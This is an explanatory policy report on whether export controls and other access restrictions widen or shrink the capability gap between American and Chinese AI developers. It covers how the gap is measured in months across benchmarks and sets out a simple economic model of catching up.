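# Do access restrictions widen or shrink the capability gap between leading and following AI developers?

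## What is being restricted, and why the effect is disputed

An access restriction is a rule or company decision that denies an AI developer something it would use to build better models, such as chips, rented computing power, the use of a stronger model, the model itself, or skilled people. The best-known restrictions are US export controls on China. The United States has controlled semiconductor exports for decades, began tightening the controls in 2018, and since October 2022 has openly aimed them at China's AI industry. American AI companies have added their own bans. The restrictions are meant to keep a lead, but experts disagree about whether they do, since denying a rival an input also gives it a reason to produce that input at home.

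The leading developer is the one with the most capable models at a given time. A following developer is one whose best model matches a level the leader reached earlier. The capability gap between them is usually measured by how many months earlier the leader reached the follower's present level. If a follower's September model matches the leader's January model, the gap in September is eight months. The leaders today are American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the followers that most worry US policymakers are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The same reasoning would apply if the roles were reversed.

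### How developers make and offer a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the best level of its day. It begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Researchers design the network and assemble the data, mostly text and computer code. During the large training run, many thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the network predicts the data well. The developer then makes the model useful as a product through further training, which involves showing it examples of good answers, setting it problems, and reinforcing the responses that solve them.

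AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train large models, to run the many smaller experiments researchers use to decide which designs to train at full scale, and to answer customers' requests (inference). A shortage can therefore hurt a company's research or sales without stopping it from training a strong model.

A developer can offer a trained model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell answers through an app or a paid programming interface, which lets it see who is using the model and cut them off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run (open weights), after which it cannot recall them. Even with a paid interface, a customer can collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

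### Five things a leader can deny

- Chips. The US government decides case by case on sales to China of processors up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and presumes refusal for stronger ones, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- Rented compute. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers need an American licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will serve Chinese companies on a large scale, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
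- Model access. Anthropic refuses service to any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported regions, wherever it operates, a policy it announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).
- Model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models.
- People and their know-how. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the order would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

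Companies alone now decide whether to restrict access to model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control. The government never enforced it (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights.

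People are a complicated case, because the follower's own government may be the one restricting their movement. Since 15 September 2026, China can bar people from leaving the country if it suspects them of breaking technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial security. Even before that, it had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling for fear that Western companies would poach them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The leader's own barriers can also help the follower. When the Trump administration planned a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B skilled-worker visas, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee warned that China would attract the talent that America deterred, Bloomberg Government reported in *New Chinese Visas to Poach US Tech Talent, House Democrat Warns* (2025).

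### Two opposing claims

Supporters of restriction argue that each chip America withholds slows Chinese progress, because better models need more compute and China cannot yet make enough good chips. Hardware figures support this argument. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, calls compute the likely decisive factor and notes that one of Huawei's newest chips still trails an Nvidia product from 2022. Huawei's output is also small. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, cites an official American estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when China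 had legally imported around a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said more than once that the company lacks chips, not money.

These figures don't measure the capability gap, because a follower with weaker chips can use more of them or get better ones by other routes. The restrictions have, at best, only partly cut off the supply of chips. Until 2024, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors. That is ten times as many as Huawei was due to make in 2025.

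James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that advancing the frontier takes ever more compute, while reaching any fixed level of capability takes less and less. If he is right, a chip shortage hinders a country that wants to lead much more than one willing to reach the same capabilities later. Sanders therefore expects a China short of chips to remain a fast follower. This is a more modest prediction than a steadily growing gap, though advocates of controls sometimes conflate the two.

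Critics counter that restrictions push followers to build substitutes and cost the leader revenue. In hardware, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, finds that date believable for older kinds of chips but not for those that train AI. Better techniques can also serve as substitutes. Chatham House argued in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that DeepSeek matched more expensive American models through better memory management and synthetic data, but acknowledged that the controls limit Chinese firms' compute.

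It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that China's government is putting well over $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. That programme began years before Washington escalated its controls, so a good part of the push for self-sufficiency would have happened anyway. Critics can fairly argue that the controls accelerated the programme, but not that they caused all of it.

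The revenue argument is that restrictions leave American chipmakers with less money to reinvest in new products. The think tank ITIF (2025) pointed to the $5.5 billion that Nvidia reported losing when Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules, and argued that the American market alone is too small to pay for the next generation of products. The argument is strongest for chips with few buyers outside China and weak when chips are scarce, because American customers then buy what Chinese customers cannot. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, a condition that matters only while supply is tight. Revenue from chip sales also goes to the chipmaker, and it helps the companies that train models only indirectly, through better or cheaper chips later.

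Restrictions on models can harm the leader more directly. Anthropic could not readily apply the June order to foreigners alone, so it shut off the two models for everyone, and general access returned about two weeks later. Just Security pointed out that controls on mere access to a model also apply inside American laboratories, where foreign employees handle unreleased models, weights and source code.

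Much of the dispute is about how AI will progress. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman have argued that chip policy depends on whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. In the first case, a lead would be hard to imitate quickly and worth protecting even at high cost. In the second, followers would catch up whatever Washington did, and American firms would have given up a market for little benefit. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, February 2026) took the second view on the ground that scaling had hit a wall. Progress during the rest of the year counts against that premise. The point about lost markets still stands, but it now makes a weaker case for loosening restrictions.

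### The actual gap and the counterfactual gap

Both camps like to argue from the record. Chinese models drew closer to American ones after the controls began, say the critics, so the controls failed. Supporters reply that the Chinese would have drawn closer still. The observation cannot settle it, because the effect of a restriction is the difference between the gap that exists and the gap that would have existed without the restriction, which is the counterfactual gap. Suppose, with invented numbers:

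| | When the restriction begins | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap, with the restriction | 12 months | 8 months |
| Counterfactual gap, without it | 12 months | 5 months |

Suppose the gap falls from 12 months to 8 after a restriction. If it would have fallen to 5 months without the restriction, the restriction widened it by 3 months. If it would have fallen only to 10, the restriction shrank it by 2. A newspaper reader would see the same 4-month fall in both cases. Similarly, a gap that grows after a restriction may have grown because the leader was spending more.

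The actual restrictions don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one month after the first AI-specific chip controls, and the surge of interest that followed changed what developers were doing. Since then the US government has tightened the rules, loosened them for the H200 and equivalent chips, and tightened them again for rented compute, while smuggling has continued.

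The AI Frontiers commentary considers what would have happened without controls when it assesses chipmaking, but not when it assesses AI models, an easy mistake even for a careful analyst. It argues that without controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have bought the most advanced Dutch lithography machines from 2019 and probably grown into the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. This comparison is speculative, but it is the right kind for judging the controls' effect. For models, the commentary notes that Chinese and American systems scored about the same on benchmarks and concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese progress. Similar scores don't establish this, because a China with SMIC in second place might have had far more compute by 2025, and perhaps better models.

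Forecasters also need to specify what they are comparing a restriction with, because they can get almost any answer if they leave this open. "Without the restriction" could mean free sale of every chip, or just the rule in force the month before. For the November 2026 rule on rented compute, the sensible comparison is with the looser rules it replaced.

### The order of work for a forecaster

The first step is to measure the current gap, since an error there affects the rest of the analysis. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

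The next step is a model of catching up, a rule for how the gap changes from month to month. A simple model needs two quantities for the follower. Its own progress is the improvement that does not depend on the leader, and its copying rate is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. In these terms, the starvation claim is that a restriction lowers one or both quantities, and the substitution claim is that the follower's own progress recovers, perhaps to above its starting level. Lost revenue slows the leader's progress in the model.

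The third step is to find comparable past cases from which to estimate two numbers. Economists and historians have measured imitation cost (what it costs to copy a product, as a share of what it cost to create) and diffusion lag (the time between a technology's first use and a follower's use of it). They have also studied latecomer advantages, the reasons progress can be cheaper or faster for those who are behind. Past embargoes show what happened to such figures under restrictions.

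The forecaster then estimates each channel, from chips to people, and combines the results. Simply adding them would mislead because the channels interact. A company short of chips has more reason to rent them abroad or to distil a rival's model, so restricting one channel increases use of the others. Chatham House similarly argues that several layers of control together are much harder to get round than one or two.

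The last step converts the gap in months into a safety lead, the time a leader can spend on safety instead of capability before a follower catches up. The safety lead may not equal the gap, because a follower may speed up while the leader pauses, and because the relevant follower is the nearest one, which may be another American company that export controls don't restrict.

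## How to measure the gap

To measure a gap in months, an analyst needs a score for each model and a rule for matching the follower's score to a date in the leader's past. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two to ten months, largely because analysts make these two choices differently. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, as Epoch AI points out.

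### Matching scores by date

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, much as an examiner can compare students who sat different papers if enough of the questions overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

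In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open models trailed. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took three steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score released by that day.
2. Go back through the record of the best models of any kind, and find the latest date when the best one was not significantly better than this open model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The average lag was four months, but this depends heavily on the definition of "not significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule favors the follower, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

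The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about three months (3.5, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3). That estimate averaged the lag over score levels since 2023, while the later one averaged it over days. Because the interval is wide and the method changed, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew.

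### Timing each threshold

The threshold method uses one benchmark at a time rather than a combined index. The analyst sets a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each score, the gap is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so.

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and it passed several thresholds. DeepSeek R1 passed the same thresholds 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, so the gap was 4.3 months.

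Few benchmarks test every model, so the analyst has to judge which thresholds an untested model probably passed first and exclude them. Luck also affects the measured gap, because the first model to pass a threshold has often scored above its true ability. Closed models get more chances at a lucky score because most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones.

A threshold count over 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot download. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

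Even R1's lag depends on the tests used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and also found R1 130 days behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of reasoning tests and found a lag twice as long. On those tests, R1 started 12 points short of the closed frontier, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

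### Looking backward and looking forward

The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can be reported as the gap in either January 2025 or September 2024. For January, it is the time since the leader reached the level that the best open model had just matched. The September figure is the time followers needed to match what was then the leader's newest model.

A forecaster needs the forward-looking gap, since the question is how long today's lead will last. But no one can yet observe it for today's best models, so a forecast has to start from the backward-looking gap and allow for change. Assuming that the gap will stay the same can lead to large errors. After R1, a forecaster who assumed this would have expected Chinese developers to match the next leading American model in about four months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model outscored it on the ECI until Moonshot AI's Kimi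 K2.5 did so in January 2026, nine months later.

Averages of past forward-looking gaps are also biased, because they include only the levels that followers have already reached and leave out the slowest cases.

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis measure catch-up time from the first leading model of each of three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. They rightly use new benchmarks for each era, because a test can no longer distinguish between models once most of them score near the top, and a fixed set of tests would show a convergence that had not happened. They find that the catch-up time halved with each era, to between 4.8 and 6 months in the latest. This trend rests on three eras whose boundaries the analysts drew afterwards, so it is a poor basis for predicting the catch-up time in the next era.

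### The gap between the United States and China since 2023

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

The widest gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The narrowest gap, four months, seems to correspond to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which scored higher than the reasoning models OpenAI had released in September but lower than the full o1 of December. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, and the gap had widened again to about eight months.

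The low point depends a lot on the timing of one release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts DeepSeek V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap in its record. R1 came out 25 days later and cut the measured lag by more than half. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day, so a forecaster who measures it only once may catch it at a peak or a trough.

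ECI scores from May 2026 allow a rough update. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5, so American models passed Kimi's level between five and eight months before its release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored nearly 8 points higher, or six to seven months of progress at the recent pace.

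By December 2026 the gap looked smaller, though on a different index. Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had already offered the model through its paid interface on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days. The 52-day figure best measures how fast Moonshot caught up with Fable 5.1, while the 93-day figure describes how far behind its best model was in December.

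### Why estimates for the same model differ

Estimates of the lag disagree most clearly for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. The tracker based on Artificial Analysis scores gives a similar lag of 2.2 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found the model similar to GPT-5 and put the lag at eight months (CAISI, 2026).

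CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and draws a trend line through each country's leading models. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high.

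V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on familiar public tests. Both solved 96 percent of the problems from one mathematics competition, and on a set of graduate-level science questions V4 Pro scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96. V4 Pro was much further behind on a private programming test, where it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78, and on abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen, where it scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79.

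The most likely explanation is that developers train their models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. Epoch considers this plausible for open models and warns that its own estimates may therefore be too low. Independent reruns of the same benchmarks do not solve the problem, because the training raises those scores too. Developers' exaggeration of their own results matters less for the gap. An analysis by the research programme SPAR found that developers' own scores were about 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

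Part of the disagreement may come from weighting. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields but reported only one test each for abstract reasoning and hacking, so two poor results can lower its estimate considerably. On the hacking test, V4 Pro solved 32 percent of the challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick unflattering ones afterwards. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI also judged that model the best from China but still behind the leading American models.

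Poor hosting can make an open model look weaker than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use another company's servers instead of the developer's, and a faulty setup there can lower the score without anyone noticing. This mostly affects private tests, so it may account for some of the 8-to-10-month gap. Poor hosting does not explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions.

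Some of the variation is real, since followers are further behind on some tasks than on others. In October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag was also about 7 months on a visual reasoning test in which models judge photographs of half-built furniture.

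### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these estimates use the dates on which companies released their models, but a company may have had a model for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 114 days, on the assumption that training of the underlying model ended in mid-February 2026. The correction is simple:

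gap between finished models = gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 back for 114 days and Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro back for 30, the 64-day gap between their releases would mean a gap of 148 days between the finished models (64 + 114 − 30). Both delays are guesses, because outsiders rarely have better information.

Changes in the release delay matter more than its length for judging restrictions. If a leader starts holding its models back two months longer, whether for safety testing or to keep them from rivals, the measured gap shrinks by up to two months even if followers have made no extra progress. A restriction on model access can therefore appear to help followers catch up only because of how analysts measure the gap.

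### Converging on one measure and diverging on another

Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in 2026. In May 2023 it had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Chinese models were still months behind on the ECI, even though the 2.7 percent difference looks like near-parity.

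Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain how both can be true. They imagine two developers who start with the same effective compute C₀, meaning computing power adjusted for better hardware and algorithms. The richer one multiplies it by *b* each year and the poorer one by a smaller factor *a*, which is still above 1. If P(C) is the performance that compute C buys, the difference after *t* years is

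P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

A measure is "meek" if the difference between the two developers' scores eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not. Every measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers end up close to the maximum. A measure without a maximum is generally meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The same ability can often be measured either way. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. One can measure the share of steps a model gets right, which cannot exceed 100 percent, or the length of task it completes half the time, which has no limit. With invented error rates:

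| | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right, first year | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Task length, first year | 69 steps | 34 steps | 35 steps |
| Steps right, later | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 points |
| Task length, later | 693 steps | 173 steps | 520 steps |

The follower has nearly caught up on accuracy but fallen far behind on task length, even though only the unit of measurement differs. Accuracy matters more to someone who checks an AI system's work every few minutes, while task length matters more to a company that wants to hand over a month-long project.

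Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on compute only delay a rival if the capability is useful up to some maximum and the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If more capability is always better, the controls can sustain a lasting gap. They add that even on a "meek" measure, where the gap eventually closes, it widens first, and this can take a long time.

Measuring the gap in months avoids much of this trouble. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's twofold, after two years the follower has the compute that the leader had after one. It is 12 months behind on both accuracy and task length, because both depend on the same compute. After four years it is 24 months behind on both, even if the two developers' accuracy scores are almost identical by then. The method fails only when scores are near a test's maximum, where the differences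 become too small to measure.

Measuring the gap in months also has a drawback, because the amount of progress in a month varies. Epoch AI found that ECI scores at the frontier have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A four-month lag in 2026 therefore means a larger difference in ability than a four-month lag in 2023.

### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure |
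|---|---|
| Did a restriction change the gap? | Months between the two countries on a single index, with the same matching rule throughout, averaged over many days |
| How soon will followers match today's best model? | The backward-looking gap on private tests, adjusted for expected changes in pace |
| When will followers have a particular dangerous ability? | The time between leader and follower passing a fixed threshold on a test of that ability |
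| How much more can the leader's models do at a given moment? | A measure without a maximum, such as task length |
| How long has the leader had a capability to itself? | The gap between releases, corrected for both sides' delays |

For a forecast that starts in December 2026, Raschka's three months is best treated as a low estimate of the gap between the United States and China, because training to the test can inflate scores on the index behind it. Earlier in the year, lags were nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Applying that ratio to Raschka's figure gives five to six months, slightly below Epoch's October figure for cybersecurity. A starting value of six months, with a plausible range of three to eight, fits most of the evidence.

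## A simple model of catching up

A forecast that starts from a six-month gap also needs a rule for how fast the follower gains on the leader. Economists have devised such rules since the 1950s, mostly to explain why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others don't.

### Why being behind can help

The economic historian Gerschenkron (1962) gave the classic account of the latecomer advantage in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. He argued that countries that industrialised late could grow faster because they borrowed advanced technology and found substitutes for whatever they lacked. England industrialised largely through the free market. As Fishlow (2003) explains in a review essay on the book, Germany made up for scarce capital with large banks, and Russia, which was further behind, relied on the state. Access restrictions affect both the borrowing and the search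 for substitutes.

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modeled the borrowing of technology mathematically. They started by observing that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their first model, a follower uses the best technology from a fixed number of years ago. They found this unrealistic because a follower has more reason to hurry when it has many profitable techniques left to adopt. In their second model, the follower therefore improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the frontier. If the frontier advances at a steady rate, that distance eventually stops changing.

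A follower catches up more slowly as it gets closer to the leader. In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) explain that copying is cheaper than inventing at first, but gets more expensive as fewer uncopied ideas remain.

The historical record supports the general idea, with exceptions. *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) compared the productivity of 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The countries that started lowest grew fastest. The rank correlation between starting productivity and growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean that the growth ranking exactly reversed the starting ranking. But all 16 countries had become rich by the time of the study, so the sample leaves out countries that never caught up. Even among the 16, the more productive countries tended to grow faster between 1938 and 1950.

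Abramovitz concluded that being behind gives a country only the potential to grow fast. To realise that potential, the country needs the education and institutions to use the leader's technology, and channels through which knowledge can reach it. Chinese AI developers clearly have the skills, since they have repeatedly matched American models within months. Access restrictions mostly affect the channels.

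### The model

Suppose that ability comes in units such that the leader gains one unit a month, so g = 1. A gap of five units is then also a gap of five months. Each month the follower gains

h + c × gap,

where h is its own progress and c is its copying rate. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, use an equation of this form for national productivity. (In Nelson and Phelps's paper, the letter h stands for education instead.)

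The gap grows by what the leader gains and shrinks by what the follower gains:

monthly change in the gap = g − h − c × gap.

The gap is steady when this change is zero, which happens when

gap = (g − h) / c.

If the gap is larger than this, the follower has more to copy and gains on the leader, and if it is smaller, the follower has less to copy and falls further behind. A follower whose own progress is slower than the leader's therefore never catches up, however well it copies. It can overtake only if h is greater than g.

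The numbers that follow are illustrative. A follower with h = 0.5 and c = 0.1 has a steady gap of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 months. At that distance, it gains half a unit a month from its own work and half a unit from copying, which together match the leader's pace.

Suppose a restriction cuts the copying rate by 30 percent, to 0.07. The follower copies only 0.35 units in the first month, so the gap starts to grow by 0.15 months each month. As the gap grows, the follower has more to copy, so the gap settles at 0.5 / 0.07 ≈ 7.1 months. If the follower responds by raising its own progress to 0.65 units a month, the gap returns to 0.35 / 0.07 = 5 months.

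If the restriction were lifted at that point, and the follower kept its own progress at 0.65 while the copying rate recovered to 0.1, the gap would fall to 3.5 months. A temporary restriction can therefore leave the leader with a smaller lead than it would have had without one.

### Two followers with the same gap

A follower with h = 0.8 and c = 0.04 also has a steady gap of 5 months (0.2 / 0.04). It does most of its own research, while the follower in the previous example depends heavily on copying. Restrictions affect the two very differently:

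| | Copying follower | Self-reliant follower |
|---|---|---|
| Own progress (h) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Copying rate (c) | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Steady gap before any restriction | 5 months | 5 months |
| Steady gap after a 30% cut in c | 7.1 months | 7.1 months |
| Own progress needed to undo that cut | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Growth of the gap after a total end to copying | 0.5 months a month | 0.2 months a month |
| Steady gap after h falls by 0.1 | 6 months | 7.5 months |

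If neither follower responds, the 30 percent cut eventually has the same effect on both. But the self-reliant follower needs to add 0.06 to its own progress to offset the cut, while the copying follower needs to add 0.15. If each added 0.1, the copying follower's gap would eventually widen to 5.7 months, while the self-reliant follower's would shrink to 3.6.

If copying stopped completely, neither follower's gap would ever level off. After a year, the follower that had relied on copying would be 11 months behind the leader, and the self-reliant one would be 7.4 months behind.

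A restriction that slows a follower's own research, as a chip shortage might, hurts the self-reliant follower more than the copying one. When the copying follower's research slows, it falls back a little, which leaves it more to copy, and so it recovers much of the loss. The self-reliant follower copies too little to recover much this way. Denying chips to a self-reliant rival should therefore hold it back more than denying it models.

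A forecaster cannot tell from the size of the gap alone how much a follower relies on copying. A steady gap of six months could result from either h = 0.4 and c = 0.1 or h = 0.88 and c = 0.02. Forecasting a restriction's effect therefore requires separate evidence on copying (c) and on the follower's own research (h).

### How long the effect takes

After a change, the gap approaches its new steady level quickly at first and then more slowly. It covers half the remaining distance every 0.69 / c months, where c is the copying rate after the change and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

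This half-life is about 10 months for the copying follower after the cut to 0.07. Its gap grows from 5 months to 5.7 after half a year, 6.2 after one year and 6.7 after two. For the self-reliant follower, whose copying rate falls to 0.028, the half-life is about 25 months, and the gap after a year is only 5.6 months. The timing of a single release can move the measured gap so much that an analyst could easily miss an increase of that size and conclude that the restriction had failed.

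Suppose the rule on rented compute that took effect in November 2026 immediately slowed the followers' own progress and affected nothing else. By the end of 2027, about three quarters of the eventual change in the gap would have happened for the copying follower, but only about two fifths for the self-reliant one. In practice the gap would change more slowly, because developers can keep using chips they already have.

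A forecaster could also estimate the copying rate from how quickly the gap recovers after a surprise. If an unexpectedly strong American model pushed the gap from 5 months to 9, the copying follower would, without a restriction, undo half of that increase in about 7 months, and the self-reliant one in about 17. In real data, new surprises usually arrive before the gap has recovered from the last one, so the forecaster would need a long record to tell the two kinds of follower apart.

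A restriction's effect can also change sign over time, because the follower loses access immediately but needs years to build substitutes. Suppose the copying follower's own progress stays at 0.5 for two years after the restriction begins, then jumps to 0.75 when new chip factories or research teams become productive. The gap would rise from 5 months to 6.7, drop below 5 nearly three years after the restriction began, and eventually settle at 3.6. Evaluators would conclude that the restriction had worked if they measured the gap after two years, but that it had backfired if they measured it after five.

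### When a restriction widens the gap

Measured in units of ability, a restriction widens the gap in the long run if

(fall in c) × (steady gap without the restriction) > (net rise in h) + (fall in g).

The left side is the copying that the follower loses each month. The right side is what the follower gains through its own extra effort, plus what the leader loses. In the example, the follower loses 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 units of copying a month, so the restriction widens the gap unless the two terms on the right add up to at least 0.15. The rise in h must be net, because a chip restriction may first lower the follower's own progress and only later lead to investment that raises it. If h falls overall, that term is negative and the restriction is more likely to widen the gap.

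The follower can make more progress of its own by moving researchers from copying to original research. Benhabib and Spiegel show that, in the simplest version of their model, a follower gains most by assigning all its researchers to copying while the gap is above a threshold, and all of them to original research once it is below. Making copying harder raises that threshold, so the follower switches to original research sooner.

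But this switch can't fully make up for the loss if the follower was already using its researchers well. It could have moved them before the restriction but didn't, because copying brought more progress. The restriction can leave the follower closer to the leader than before only if it brings in new resources, such as government money the follower would not otherwise have received, or corrects underinvestment in original research. The follower might have underinvested because the benefits come late or go partly to other companies. Critics who expect restrictions to backfire therefore need to show one of these effects, not just that Chinese companies have changed what they work on.

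A restriction can slow the leader by reducing its sales. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, a 1994 working paper, models research effort as depending on what inventions earn at home and abroad, so losing a foreign market weakens the incentive to invent. Suppose the restriction on the copying follower also slows the leader by 5 percent, to g = 0.95. The steady gap is then 0.45 / 0.07 = 6.4 units instead of 7.1. That is 6.8 months, because a slower leader takes longer to cover each unit. The leader would have to lose 23 percent of its pace to cancel the restriction's effect on the gap in months, and lost chip sales would have to do great damage to American AI research to slow it that much.

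Restrictions on copying can also speed up the leader. Barro and Sala-i-Martin find that when intellectual property is poorly protected, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. If a ban on distillation protects an AI company's sales, the company may invest more, which would raise g.

### Testing the assumptions

The simple model assumes constant rates, so copying contributes more progress the further behind the follower is, without limit. Benhabib and Spiegel compared this with a version in which this contribution levels off, so that a follower can fall behind for good. Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the version with a limit. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35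 years.

A limit would make restrictions much more powerful. Suppose the follower can never gain more than 0.6 units a month from copying the leader. Together with its own progress of 0.5, that is enough to keep up. If a restriction cuts the maximum by 30 percent, to 0.42, the follower's total progress can't exceed 0.92, which is less than the leader's, so the gap grows forever instead of settling two months higher. But countries with less than two years of schooling are a poor guide to well-staffed AI companies that are a few months behind. A limit seems more likely to come from compute, because a developer also needs chips to train a model on what it has copied.

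The follower's own progress may not be constant either. Abramovitz suggested that a country's ability to use technology can grow as it catches up, which could carry it past the leader. In AI, a company that starts by copying may train the researchers who later make its original discoveries. An early restriction could then prevent more progress than the formula implies, and a late one could prevent less.

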